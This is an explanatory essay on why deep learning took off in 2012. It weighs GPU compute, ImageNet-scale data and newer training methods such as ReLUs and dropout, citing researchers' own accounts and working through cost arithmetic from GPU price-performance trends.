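# GPU compute and ImageNet-scale data as explanations for the timing of deep learning's success

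## What happened in 2012 and what an explanation of its timing must show

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a neural network for recognizing objects in photographs, at the University of Toronto. In 2012 it won the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), a yearly image recognition contest, by about eleven percentage points. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a short history for the Computer History Museum, Hsu (2025) notes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards. The dominance of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is usually dated from this win. But the basic design was already in use by 1989, when researchers were training small networks of the same kind to read handwritten digits. There is some dispute about why the approach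 took another 23 years to succeed on ordinary photographs. The usual explanations are cheap computation, large collections of labeled images, and better training methods.

### How a convolutional network learns

A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs $y_i$ of the units below it by adjustable weights $w_{ji}$, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

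$$x_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,y_i, \qquad y_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}$$

In a neural network that recognizes images, the bottom layer holds the brightness of each pixel and the top layer has one unit per category. The weights determine what the network computes, so training means finding good weights.

The hard part is that a weight low in the network affects the final answer only by way of everything above it. Backpropagation deals with this. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set it out for a general audience of scientists. First the network computes its outputs for an example, and the error is $E=\tfrac12\sum_j (y_j-d_j)^2$, where $d_j$ is the desired output of unit $j$. Then the calculation runs backward from the top layer, where $\partial E/\partial y_j = y_j-d_j$, by the chain rule of calculus:

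$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}=\frac{\partial E}{\partial y_j}\,y_j(1-y_j),\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}}=\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\,y_i,\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial y_i}=\sum_j \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\,w_{ji}$$

The middle expression gives the rate at which the error changes with each weight. The last one gives the quantity needed to repeat the calculation for the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. Each weight then moves slightly in the direction that lowers the error, $\Delta w=-\varepsilon\,\partial E/\partial w$, and the process repeats with more examples. A weakness of this curve is that $y_j(1-y_j)$ never exceeds 1/4, so the error signal tends to fade as it passes down through many layers.

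A convolutional network assumes that the same local features can appear anywhere in an image. In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every unit below. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input from only a small patch, and all the units that detect the same feature share one set of weights, as if a single small filter slid across the picture. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network with filters of 5 by 5 pixels. The 576 units of each first-layer "feature map" shared 26 weights (25 for the patch and one constant). With four such maps, the layer had almost 60,000 connections but only 104 weights to learn. Further layers lowered the resolution by averaging neighboring outputs and applied new filters to the result. The whole network had 98,442 connections and 2,578 free weights, and it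 misclassified 3.4% of the test digits, most of which came from envelopes in the US mail. A network with fewer free weights needs fewer examples to learn them.

Credit for this combination is disputed. Schmidhuber, whose laboratory built rival networks, traces the architecture to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1979 and its pairing with backpropagation to Alex Waibel in 1987, before Le Cun's work. The dispute matters little for explaining the timing of 2012, because all sides agree that both ideas were in working use by 1989.

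### AlexNet and the 2012 contest

ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million labeled photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. The contest used a subset with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Each entry could make five guesses per test image, and its score, the top-5 error, was the share of images whose correct label was not among them.

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe a network with eight layers of weights, five convolutional and three fully connected. The first layer slides 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels over a color image in steps of four pixels, the next four apply hundreds of smaller filters to the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network was too big for one graphics card's memory,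 so they split it across two.

| | Le Cun and colleagues, 1989 | Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 9,840 | about 1.2 million |
| Numbers per input image | 256 | 150,528 |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |
| Adjustable weights | 2,578 | 60 million |
| Passes through the images | 30 | about 90 |
| Training time | about 3 days, one Sun workstation | 5–6 days, two GTX 580 cards |

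Training took about the same number of days in both years, but the amount of computation a machine could do in that time changed.

The GTX 580 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip built to draw images for video games. It does many simple calculations in parallel, whereas an ordinary processor (CPU) does only a few at a time. This suits convolution, which consists of millions of independent multiplications. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives about 1.6 trillion FLOP/s for each of the two cards and about 0.2 trillion for a four-core CPU of the time.

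The same chapter estimates AlexNet's training compute, the total number of operations needed to train the network once. Processing one image takes about $10^9$ multiply-and-add steps, at two FLOP each. The backward calculation costs about twice as much as the forward one, which brings in a factor of three. Over 1.2 million images and 90 passes, that gives

$$10^9 \times 2 \times 3 \times 1.2\times 10^6 \times 90 \approx 6.5\times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

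At their theoretical peak speed, the two cards would have needed 2.4 days for this, so Krizhevsky's hand-written GPU code ran them at somewhat under half that speed. The figure covers a single training run. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, so the project as a whole must have used far more computation.

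Computation and data matter for different parts of the network. Dive into Deep Learning tallies the weights and computation in each layer of a slightly smaller version. The convolutional layers hold 8% of the weights but do 95% of the multiplying and adding, because they reuse each weight all over the image. The fully connected layers hold the other 92%. So the need for fast chips comes mostly from the convolutional layers, and the risk of memorizing the training images comes mostly from the fully connected layers.

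In the official ImageNet (2012) results, the Toronto team had a top-5 error of 15.3%, and the runner-up, a group at the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. The next two teams, one from Oxford and one from Xerox and the French institute INRIA, had 27.0% and 27.1%. All three rivals used the standard method of the day, in which people designed the features to extract from an image and learning happened mainly in the final classifier, which sorted those features into categories. The method had nearly stopped improving. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the 2011 winner did only slightly better than the 2010 winner.

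Krizhevsky and colleagues reached the 15.3% figure by averaging the predictions of seven networks. Two of the seven had an extra layer and had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. The other five had trained only on the contest's own images, and averaging those five gave 16.4%. A single network had an error of 18.2% on the validation images, where, in the team's experience, scores differed from test scores by no more than 0.1 points. Averaging five networks therefore reduced the error by a little under two points, and adding the other two reduced it by about one more. A single AlexNet would still have beaten the Tokyo entry, itself a weighted combination of several classifiers, by eight points, and that gap is the fairer measure of what the network added.

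### Three candidate explanations

Most accounts name three ingredients that came together in 2012, but they disagree on which three. Dive into Deep Learning lists the ImageNet data, GPUs fast enough to train tens of millions of weights in days, and a set of newer training practices: ReLUs (units with a simpler curve, which learn faster), dropout (switching off random units during training to prevent memorization) and data augmentation (making altered copies of the training images). Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, instead named neural networks, big data and GPU computing in an interview quoted by Understanding AI. Hsu names the same three as Li and adds that each "needed the other". The QEPrize (2025), an engineering award, similarly honored four people for the concepts of neural networks, two for the hardware and Li for the data.

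The two lists differ in one entry, and that difference matters for explaining the date. Neural networks trained by backpropagation were a quarter of a century old in 2012, so they help explain how AlexNet worked but not why it arrived when it did. ReLUs and dropout were new, so they are possible explanations. The three candidates for the timing are therefore computation, labeled data and training methods.

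One way to combine the compute and data explanations is to posit an overhang, a stock of hardware or data larger than current methods exploit, so that supplying one missing piece can bring a sudden gain. On this reading, fast gaming chips and millions of labeled photographs had accumulated while vision researchers kept using hand-designed features, and AlexNet produced a large gain at once by using both.

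### Why it worked and why it came then

The philosopher David Lewis describes a car crash with several joint causes, including an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Together they make the crash likely, and without any one of them it would probably not have happened. Suppose the same driver had taken the same corner every night for a month, drunk and on the same tire, and crashed on a Tuesday, the first icy night. The tire and the drinking would still be causes of the crash, but the ice would explain why it happened on Tuesday.

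Anything that explains the timing of deep learning's success must have changed shortly before 2012. How shortly depends on the comparison. Two decades of faster chips and the whole of the web could explain why success came in 2012 rather than 1992, but most of that was already in place by 2010, so it does little to explain why success did not come then. CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on graphics cards, was also available by then, having been announced in 2006, as was ImageNet, which appeared in 2009. The remaining candidates are faster cards, the newest training methods, and the possibility that nobody had yet combined the hardware, data and methods at this scale. The last deserves more attention than it usually gets. According to Hsu, Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet only in 2011, and the tuning then took a year.

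A third comparison, between AlexNet and its rivals in the same contest, leads to a different answer. Every team had the same 1.2 million images, so the contest data cannot explain why Toronto beat Tokyo, though they may explain why no neural network had won on photographs in 2005.

Suppose that success required a certain minimum of each ingredient, and write $t_C$, $t_D$ and $t_M$ for the years in which computation, data and methods reached their minimum. The earliest possible date is then

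$$T=\max(t_C,\,t_D,\,t_M),$$

and the last ingredient to arrive sets it. This has a lopsided consequence. If fast enough GPUs came last, then finishing ImageNet five years sooner would have changed nothing, while finishing it five years later would have held everything up. "AlexNet needed ImageNet" and "ImageNet set the date" are separate claims, and the first is much easier to support. When Understanding AI says that AlexNet would not have succeeded without the dataset, it supports only the first.

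Taken literally, the rule gives an awkward result for those who credit GPUs and ImageNet-scale data. The newest named ingredient in the system is dropout, since the dropout paper that Krizhevsky and colleagues cite dates from 2012. If dropout was indispensable, it set the date. Experiments can test whether it was. Computation has no single arrival date because chips got faster year by year, so finding $t_C$ means working out when the necessary number of operations came within a research group's budget.

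Fixed minimums are also too simple, because the inputs can partly substitute for one another. Krizhevsky and colleagues report several such substitutions. A small test network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than one with an older activation function, so in that case a change of method had the same effect as faster chips. Cropping and mirroring produced up to 2,048 variants of each photograph, a poor substitute for more data because the variants closely resemble each other. Dropout used extra computation to compensate for a shortage of images, roughly doubling the number of training steps. They present even the convolutional design as prior knowledge that compensates for missing data.

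When inputs can substitute for one another, no single one determines the date, so it is more useful to estimate how many years of delay the absence of each would have caused. As a rough illustration, if the computation available for a given sum doubles every two years, a sixfold speedup is worth about 2.6 doublings, or about five years of waiting for better chips. The real figure for AlexNet could well be smaller or larger, because the sixfold speedup was measured on a four-layer network with a much easier set of images and, according to the paper, the size of the speedup varies with the architecture.

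Several kinds of evidence bear on those delays. The researchers involved have given their accounts, and prices and chip speeds show when a run of this size became affordable. Experimenters have removed parts of the 2012 network, given a 1989 network later methods or more data, and varied the number of labeled images. Other evidence comes from earlier projects that had only some of the ingredients, measurements of how much computation better methods save, and long-term records of how much computation AI systems have used.

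## What the researchers involved have said about the cause

AlexNet's creators, several of their competitors, and several researchers whose work it relied on have explained its success in papers, lectures and interviews. Most now credit computation and data. A few years before 2012, Hinton credited deep learning's progress to a training method that AlexNet did not use.

### Computation and data

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in their 2012 paper that convolutional networks had been "prohibitively expensive" to apply on a large scale to high-resolution images. They said that GPUs running well-optimized code were now powerful enough to train large networks, and that ImageNet had enough labeled examples to do so without severe overfitting (memorizing the training images and doing badly on new ones). They added that all their experiments suggested the results would improve "simply by waiting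 for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". This prediction implies that computation and data were still limits in 2012, but not that they had been the only limits before.

The prologue they added to the 2017 reprint makes a broader claim. They recalled that in the 1980s, networks with many layers proved very hard to train, and many researchers concluded that learning from random initial weights was too difficult. The three called this conclusion incorrect and said the networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". They did not mention training methods in this explanation.

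After his 2024 Nobel Prize, Hinton repeated the point in an interview with Mitchell for *Machine Learning*, a podcast series on the history of the field. He said that he and his colleagues thought in the 1980s that they had solved everything, and that in a sense they had: "It's just we needed more data and more compute." He called better kinds of neuron and better ways to prevent memorization "other little problems". He argued that neural networks succeeded in speech recognition in 2009, before they did in vision, because speech researchers already had millions of examples and speech is easier.

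In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2022) puts hardware first. Under the heading "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", he argues that the recent breakthroughs came from algorithms of the last millennium and would have been impossible without faster machines. He estimates that computation has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. At that rate, a dollar bought about 100 times as much computation in 2012 as in 2002. But such a steady trend does not explain the timing by itself, because it gives no reason why a 100-fold increase was enough when a 50-fold increase was not.

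A founder of Thinking Machines, a company that built highly parallel computers in the 1980s, told Web of Stories that people tried neural networks on them, but that the machines were "thousands of times too slow to really make it work". Parallel hardware therefore existed well before 2012, but hardware fast enough for neural networks was new.

Fei-Fei Li has stressed the importance of data. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI. She had seen its value as a doctoral student, when she built a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories and found that her algorithms did better when she trained them on it. But her memoir also contains some of the best evidence that data was not enough. The winners of two ImageNet contests were both built on support vector machines, a popular type of classifier, and brought only small gains. Li began to wonder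 whether ImageNet was too much for most algorithms to handle. She and most of her colleagues regarded neural networks as a "dusty artifact", and she did not expect them to solve the problem.

Richard Sutton made the most general case for computation in his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and had no part in AlexNet. He argued that general methods that use growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and he drew his examples from chess, Go, speech and vision. In vision, researchers had replaced hand-designed feature detectors with networks that build in little more than convolution. His argument concerns trends over decades, so accepting it in 2005 would not have helped anyone predict whether the breakthrough would come in 2008 or 2015.

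### Accounts that also blame the training methods

In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, part of an online course, Hinton (2012) explained why most machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. He said that computers were thousands of times too slow, labeled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and initial weights were typically so small that the error signal died away as it passed down through the layers.

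Hinton displayed a bet from 1995 to show how badly experts had misjudged the problem. Larry Jackel of Bell Labs had bet that researchers would have a theory by 2000 of why big networks worked well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, had bet that nobody would be using such networks by 2005. Both were wrong. Hinton thought the obstacle had been "a practical limitation not a theoretical one".

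A later version of his list names four problems and gives larger numbers. *A brief history of deep learning*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, reports it second-hand: the labeled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, "we initialized the weights in a stupid way", and "we used the wrong type of non-linearity" (the function each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs).

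The numbers in the two versions differ by a factor of ten for data and a thousand for speed. A rough check is possible. The 1989 digit network had 98,442 connections, and its training took 30 passes through 9,840 images. Costed in the same way as AlexNet, that comes to

$$98{,}442 \times 2 \times 3 \times 9{,}840 \times 30 \approx 1.7\times 10^{11}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

AlexNet's training took a few million times as much computation as the 1989 network's and used about 120 times as many images, so "millions" is about right for computation and "hundreds" for data. "Thousands" would fit the data only from a smaller starting point, such as the family-tree example in the 1986 backpropagation paper, for which Hinton had 104 training examples. It would fit computation from a later starting point, since at Schmidhuber's rate computation grew by a factor of 1,000 in the 15 years from 1997 to 2012. Hinton's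 figures are reasonable orders of magnitude, counted from different dates, but they don't show how much each of the four faults contributed.

Anyone in 1990 who knew what to change could have corrected bad initial weights and the wrong non-linearity with a few lines of code. Kurenkov (2020), in *A Brief History of Neural Nets and Deep Learning*, suggests why that knowledge came late. He writes that once researchers had seen from GPUs how much computing power mattered, they went back and asked why backpropagation had failed. Between 2009 and 2011, three groups compared activation functions, and all found that the very simple ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, tended to work best. If Kurenkov is right, computing power helped to produce some of the better methods, and an account that treats the two as separate causes will give computing power too little credit.

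The initial weights probably matter less for AlexNet than for deep networks in general. In his lecture, Hinton made an exception for convolutional networks, which had always worked with many layers, and Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio made the same exception in a 2007 paper that Kurenkov quotes. Ilya Sutskever was more worried about initial weights. In 2015 remarks discussed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, he took care to explain how poorly chosen ones can keep a network from learning.

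"Deep learning", the 2015 *Nature* review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, gives much more credit to methods. It attributes the 2012 result to efficient use of GPUs, ReLUs, dropout, and extra training examples made by deforming existing ones. Three of these four are methods, and the review mentions ImageNet only as the dataset on which the network succeeded. Two years later, Hinton co-authored the prologue that attributed neural networks' earlier failures only to a lack of data and computation.

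The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because they address different questions. The review explains why AlexNet beat rivals that had the same images, so it names what the Toronto team did differently. The prologue explains why deep networks disappointed in the 1980s, and over that longer period the lack of data and computation far outweighs every other factor.

In the historical notes of their 2016 textbook, *Deep Learning*, Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and Aaron Courville attributed most of the improvement in neural network performance between 1986 and 2015 to larger datasets and to larger networks, which faster computers and better software had made possible. They wrote that a few changes in method had also helped noticeably, chiefly ReLUs and an error measure better suited to classification. They ranked these factors by their share of the total gain over three decades, but gave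 no measurements. A method that contributed little to that total could still have been the last thing missing in 2012.

### The earlier case for pretraining

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to find good initial weights by first training a network's layers on unlabeled data. According to Kurenkov, this unsupervised pretraining was the breakthrough that rekindled interest in neural networks, and for some years Hinton presented it as the solution to their earlier problems. In the abstract of *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, an undated talk from that period, Hinton wrote that deep networks had fallen out of favor because labeled data was scarce and good weights were hard to find, and that pretraining could overcome both problems. He did not list slow computers among the causes.

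In *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, Hinton wrote that the human object recognition system has about a trillion connections and that computer vision would probably need a similar number of weights. He said this made it "necessary to learn useful feature detectors from unlabeled examples". In a talk transcribed by VoiceTube, he advised, "don't try and use the answer to design feature detectors".

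In 2012, Krizhevsky trained AlexNet's feature detectors from the labels, and the network, which had 60 million weights, won the ImageNet competition. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they had left out unsupervised pretraining to keep the experiments simple, and that they expected it would help.

Hinton's explanations from before and after 2012 overlap, since both include the scarcity of labeled data. Pretraining was a way around that scarcity, and ImageNet removed much of the need for pretraining. Hinton was also an early advocate of GPUs. He told Mitchell that in 2009 he had advised an audience of a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, which would make their programs about thirty times faster. He was still giving the older account in May 2019. In an interview quoted by New Savanna (2019), he said that nobody in the 1980s knew how to train most deep networks, then turned to the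 unsupervised method he had come up with in about 2005.

The 2009 speech recognition result has been used to support all of these explanations. Hinton now cites it as evidence for the importance of data. The University of Waterloo notes cite it as proof that well-chosen initial weights work, since Hinton's students had pretrained their networks. Kurenkov partly credits the GPUs the students used. All three factors were present, so the result cannot show which mattered most.

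### Interests and hindsight

Researchers tend to credit what they contributed. Li built a dataset and stresses data, which is partly why her admission that two years of ImageNet contests had produced little is notable. Schmidhuber acknowledges that his history, which features his own team's work prominently, may seem to involve a conflict of interest. His emphasis on hardware also suits his claims to priority. If only faster machines were missing, the credit for the ideas belongs to whoever published them decades ago, and he says his group published many of them in 1990 and 1991.

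As the best-known advocate of backpropagation, Hinton benefits if the explanation is that backpropagation was right all along. But he also has an interest in crediting other techniques, since pretraining and dropout came from his group and he told Mitchell that he suggested ReLUs for AlexNet. He is therefore playing down his own work when he calls the choice of neuron a little problem and puts the gain from dropout at "about one percent". Those statements deserve more trust than the rest of his testimony, although he and his students called dropout "very effective" in 2012.

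The 2012 paper is also somewhat at odds with the 2017 prologue in what it says about ReLUs. Krizhevsky and colleagues listed the network's unusual features in order of importance and put ReLUs first. With the older neuron types, they wrote, "we would not have been able to experiment with such large neural networks". If that is true, success required more than additional data and computation.

One way to reconcile the two is to treat ReLUs as saving computation. If the sixfold speedup from the team's small test network had also applied to AlexNet, a training run without ReLUs would have taken a month or more instead of five or six days. A year of tuning would then have allowed about 11 consecutive runs instead of about 66. Krizhevsky could still have completed a single run, but he would have had far fewer chances to find settings that worked. Adding altered copies of the training images similarly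 reduced the need for new data. The team reported that without these copies, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks.

On this reading, the prologue is correct but incomplete, because how much data and computation a network needs depends on the methods used to train it. According to the team, two GTX 580 cards and 1.2 million images would not have been enough for this project with the methods of 1989.

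Schmidhuber's history can be used to defend the hardware explanation. He traces ReLUs to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1969 and dropout to a technique that Hanson introduced in 1990. If he is right, the methods also existed before the hardware was fast enough. But researchers are unlikely to use a method if they do not know that it matters, and the comparisons that showed the value of ReLUs date from 2009 to 2011. The two views differ on whether anyone could have made those comparisons much earlier on slower machines, and researchers' recollections cannot settle that.

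Hinton's interview with Mitchell also suggests a cause that is on none of these lists, which is whether anyone was willing to do the work. Hinton said that once ImageNet existed, LeCun realized a neural network could win the contest and tried to get the students and postdocs in his laboratory to build one, but they all declined. In Toronto, Hinton did not much want to work on it either, and the project went ahead because Sutskever was sure it would succeed and Krizhevsky could write exceptionally fast code for multiple GPUs. This account rests on Hinton's memory, and some of the events took place in LeCun's laboratory rather than his own. If it is accurate, a willing student in New York might have achieved the result about a year earlier, with the same images and only slightly older chips.

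## Cost arithmetic: when enough computation became affordable

If slow computers held neural networks back, it should be possible to estimate when computers became fast enough. The calculation requires an estimate of AlexNet's training compute and a record of how much computation a research group could buy in earlier years. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to tell whether anyone could have used the older chips to train such a network.

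### AlexNet's training compute, estimated two ways

OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, estimated AlexNet's training compute as part of a survey of well-known AI systems. One of its methods is the operation count that gave 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in *Dive into Deep Learning*, but with 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image instead of a round billion:

$$1.2\times10^6 \times 90 \times 0.75\times10^9 \times 2 \times 3 \approx 4.9\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

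OpenAI's own total is 4.7 × 10¹⁷, a little below the product of these rounded inputs.

The other method ignores the network's design and starts from the hardware. Two GTX 580 cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, ran for about 5.5 days. OpenAI assumed that they reached 33% of their peak, a typical figure in its own experience with GPUs:

$$2 \times 1.58\times10^{12} \times (5.5 \times 86{,}400) \times 0.33 \approx 5.0\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

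The two calculations agree closely, which is reassuring because they share almost no inputs. The agreement also means that Krizhevsky's cards ran at about a third of their peak speed, or roughly half a trillion FLOP/s each. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, lists 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the training run.

OpenAI aimed only for estimates that were right within a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough for dating, because if hardware doubles in speed about every two years, an error of a factor of two moves the date by about two years.

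### Projecting the cost backward

Suppose that a given sum of money bought half as much speed for every two years before 2012. A run that took 5.5 days in 2012 would then have taken

$$5.5 \times 2^{(2012-y)/2}\ \text{days}$$

in year $y$ on equipment of the same price. This gives 31 days in 2007, 176 days (nearly six months) in 2002, and about 15 years in 1992. On these figures AlexNet was out of the question in 1992, but someone patient could have trained it in 2002.

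The projection assumes the network, images and training methods of 2012. It also assumes that older chips would have reached the same share of their peak speed, that the network would have fit in their memory, and that nothing would have interrupted a run lasting months. The two-year figure comes from Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, rather than from measurements of what graphics cards cost.

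Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* covers 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 models in the data that machine learning researchers commonly used, and 2.95 years for the models with the best speed per dollar in each month. Epoch AI suspects that the faster rate among commonly used models came partly from laboratories choosing better cards over time.

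Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 of Nvidia's more expensive data center cards, released from 2007 to 2025. Speed per dollar on 32-bit numbers, the kind AlexNet used, grew by 31.3% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. That average includes special matrix units that Nvidia added long after AlexNet. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimates much slower progress, with prices falling tenfold in about 17 years.

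The table applies each rate to AlexNet's 5.5 days. The last row uses the rate that Schmidhuber gives for computation in general.

| Measure of speed per dollar | Doubling time | Run in 2007 | Run in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, recent GPUs | 5.1 years | 11 days | 21 days |
| Epoch AI, best GPU each month | 2.95 years | 18 days | 58 days |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, datacenter GPUs | 2.5 years | 21 days | 84 days |
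| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2.46 years | 23 days | 92 days |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used in machine learning | 2.07 years | 29 days | 157 days |
| Moore's law | 2 years | 31 days | 176 days |
| Schmidhuber, tenfold every five years | 1.5 years | 55 days | 550 days |

Slower hardware progress implies shorter training runs in earlier years, because the calculation works backward from 2012. The more slowly cards improved, the closer the older ones were to those of 2012. Taken at face value, most of the measured trends therefore weaken the computation explanation. At Epoch AI's main rate, a student with AlexNet's design and budget could have trained the network in about three weeks in 2007 and three months in 2002.

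### Why the projection fails before 2007

None of the GPU datasets reaches back to 2002. Epoch AI had data on older cards but dropped everything before 2006, partly because the makers did not publish comparable speeds and partly because those cards could not do general-purpose computing the way later ones could. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, earlier Nvidia chips had separate units for different steps in drawing a picture, and in 2006 the company replaced these with a single pool of identical processing cores that could perform a broader range of operations. CUDA came out in 2007, according to Hsu, and let programmers write for those cores in a version of C.

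So a researcher in 2002 would realistically have used an ordinary processor. Even a four-core processor from 2012 would have needed about 165 days to train AlexNet at the 17% of peak speed that OpenAI assumes for processors. Epoch AI quotes a long-run trend in which processors' speed per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years. At that rate, a 2002 machine of the same price would have been 20 times slower and taken about nine years, far longer than the three to six months in the table.

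Some researchers ran neural networks on graphics cards before CUDA, and their results show how little of the cards' speed they could use. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, reported a 20-fold speedup on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro. But they used the card only to run a trained network that searched images for text, and the network was tiny, with 30 units in each hidden layer.

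Training followed a year later, when Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a two-layer network to recognize handwritten digits on graphics cards that cost $200 to $500. Steinkraus and Simard worked at Microsoft, where the three had been developing the idea since at least December 2003, the priority date of their patent application, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*. They had to write the calculation as instructions for drawing triangles, with the "color" of each pixel standing for a number in the network. The card could not pass information between pixels while drawing them, so even adding up a row of products, the most basic operation in a neural network, took several rounds of drawing. One pass of training used about twenty of these small drawing programs.

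The best usable result from a graphics card was 3.3 times the speed of a 3 GHz Pentium 4 processor. Intel's mathematics library made the processor 2.2 times faster, which left the card only 1.5 times as fast. On a smaller network, the processor was faster than the card. An ATI card was faster than both but worked with 24-bit numbers. Training adds up very many tiny changes to the weights, and at that precision too many of them were lost to rounding, so the network's final error was about twice as high as on the processor.

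These figures can be used to check the projection. In the largest test the processor handled 89 training images a second, so the faster usable card handled about 290. The network had about 794,000 weights, and at six operations per weight for each image, the card was doing about 1.4 billion FLOP/s. At that rate, two such cards would have needed more than five years to train AlexNet, about 30 times the 62 days that the two-year rule gives for 2005. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the old cards, because a fully connected network that takes one image at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. A convolutional network reuses each weight many times and would probably have achieved more FLOP/s. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla and two colleagues at Microsoft trained convolutional networks on a graphics card, but it was only about four times as fast as a processor.

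### What changed by 2009

Two groups published much larger speedups in 2009, both using CUDA. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained networks on unlabeled image patches with an Nvidia GTX 280. The card was 12 to 72 times faster than a two-core processor running a highly tuned library, and the gain was largest for the biggest networks. A network with 45 million weights took 29 minutes per million examples on the card and more than a day on the processor. They estimated that a four-layer network with 100 million weights would take about a day to train instead of several weeks. The comparable networks they found in earlier papers had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights, and they attributed part of the difference to computing time.

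Much of the work went into limiting data transfers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took 20 milliseconds, but arithmetic took up only 0.5% of that time, and the rest went to moving numbers in and out of the card's memory. Raina and colleagues reduced these transfers by keeping the weights on the card permanently and sending the training examples in large batches.

Scherer and Behnke (2009), at the University of Bonn, did the same for convolutional networks, the type AlexNet would use. In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, they reported training these networks with backpropagation on a GTX 285 and measured speedups of 95 to 115 times. They wrote that until then it had been "impossible" to study deep convolutional networks with high-resolution images.

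| Work | What the card did | Speedup | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | Ran a trained text detector | about 20 | A processor |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | Trained a two-layer network | up to 3.3 | A single-core Pentium 4 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | Trained convolutional networks | about 4 | A processor |
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | Trained networks on unlabeled images | 12–72 | A two-core processor with a tuned library |
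| Scherer and Behnke, 2009 | Trained convolutional networks | 95–115 | One processor core |

The baselines differ, so the numbers in the table are not directly comparable. A program that used all of a processor's cores would have reduced Scherer and Behnke's lead in particular. Still, the change between 2006 and 2009 is far too large for different baselines to explain.

There are three ways to estimate how long AlexNet would have taken on a pair of 2009 cards, and they give roughly similar answers:

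- The GTX 285 had a peak speed of 1.06 trillion FLOP/s, two-thirds that of the GTX 580. At the same share of peak, two of them would have needed about 8 days.
- Raina and colleagues' 45-million-weight network needed roughly ten operations per weight for each example, which means that their card sustained about 260 billion FLOP/s. Two cards at that speed would have needed about 11 days.
- One of Scherer and Behnke's largest networks took 34.1 milliseconds to process an image in training. AlexNet's training processed 108 million images, counting repeats. At 34.1 milliseconds each, two cards would have needed three weeks. This network had fewer filters than AlexNet, but its input images contained seven times as many numbers.

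The two-year rule gives 16 days for 2009, which is within this range, but it is far off for 2005. Although chips had been getting faster steadily, the computation that neural network researchers could get from a $500 card rose abruptly between 2005 and 2009, when cards became programmable.

Memory is the other weak point. A card with too little memory cannot do a run at all, while a slow chip only makes it longer. Krizhevsky's network needed two cards with 3 gigabytes each, and the cards that the Stanford and Bonn groups used in 2009 had 1 gigabyte. AlexNet's 60 million weights would have fitted, since they take up only about 0.24 gigabytes, but backpropagation also has to store the intermediate results for every image in a batch until the backward pass uses them. Scherer and Behnke could process only a few dozen large images at once, and they merged two kinds of layer to cut the memory per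 feature map to a quarter. A 2009 version of AlexNet would have needed smaller batches, more cards or a similar compromise, which would have taken extra time and effort but probably not years.

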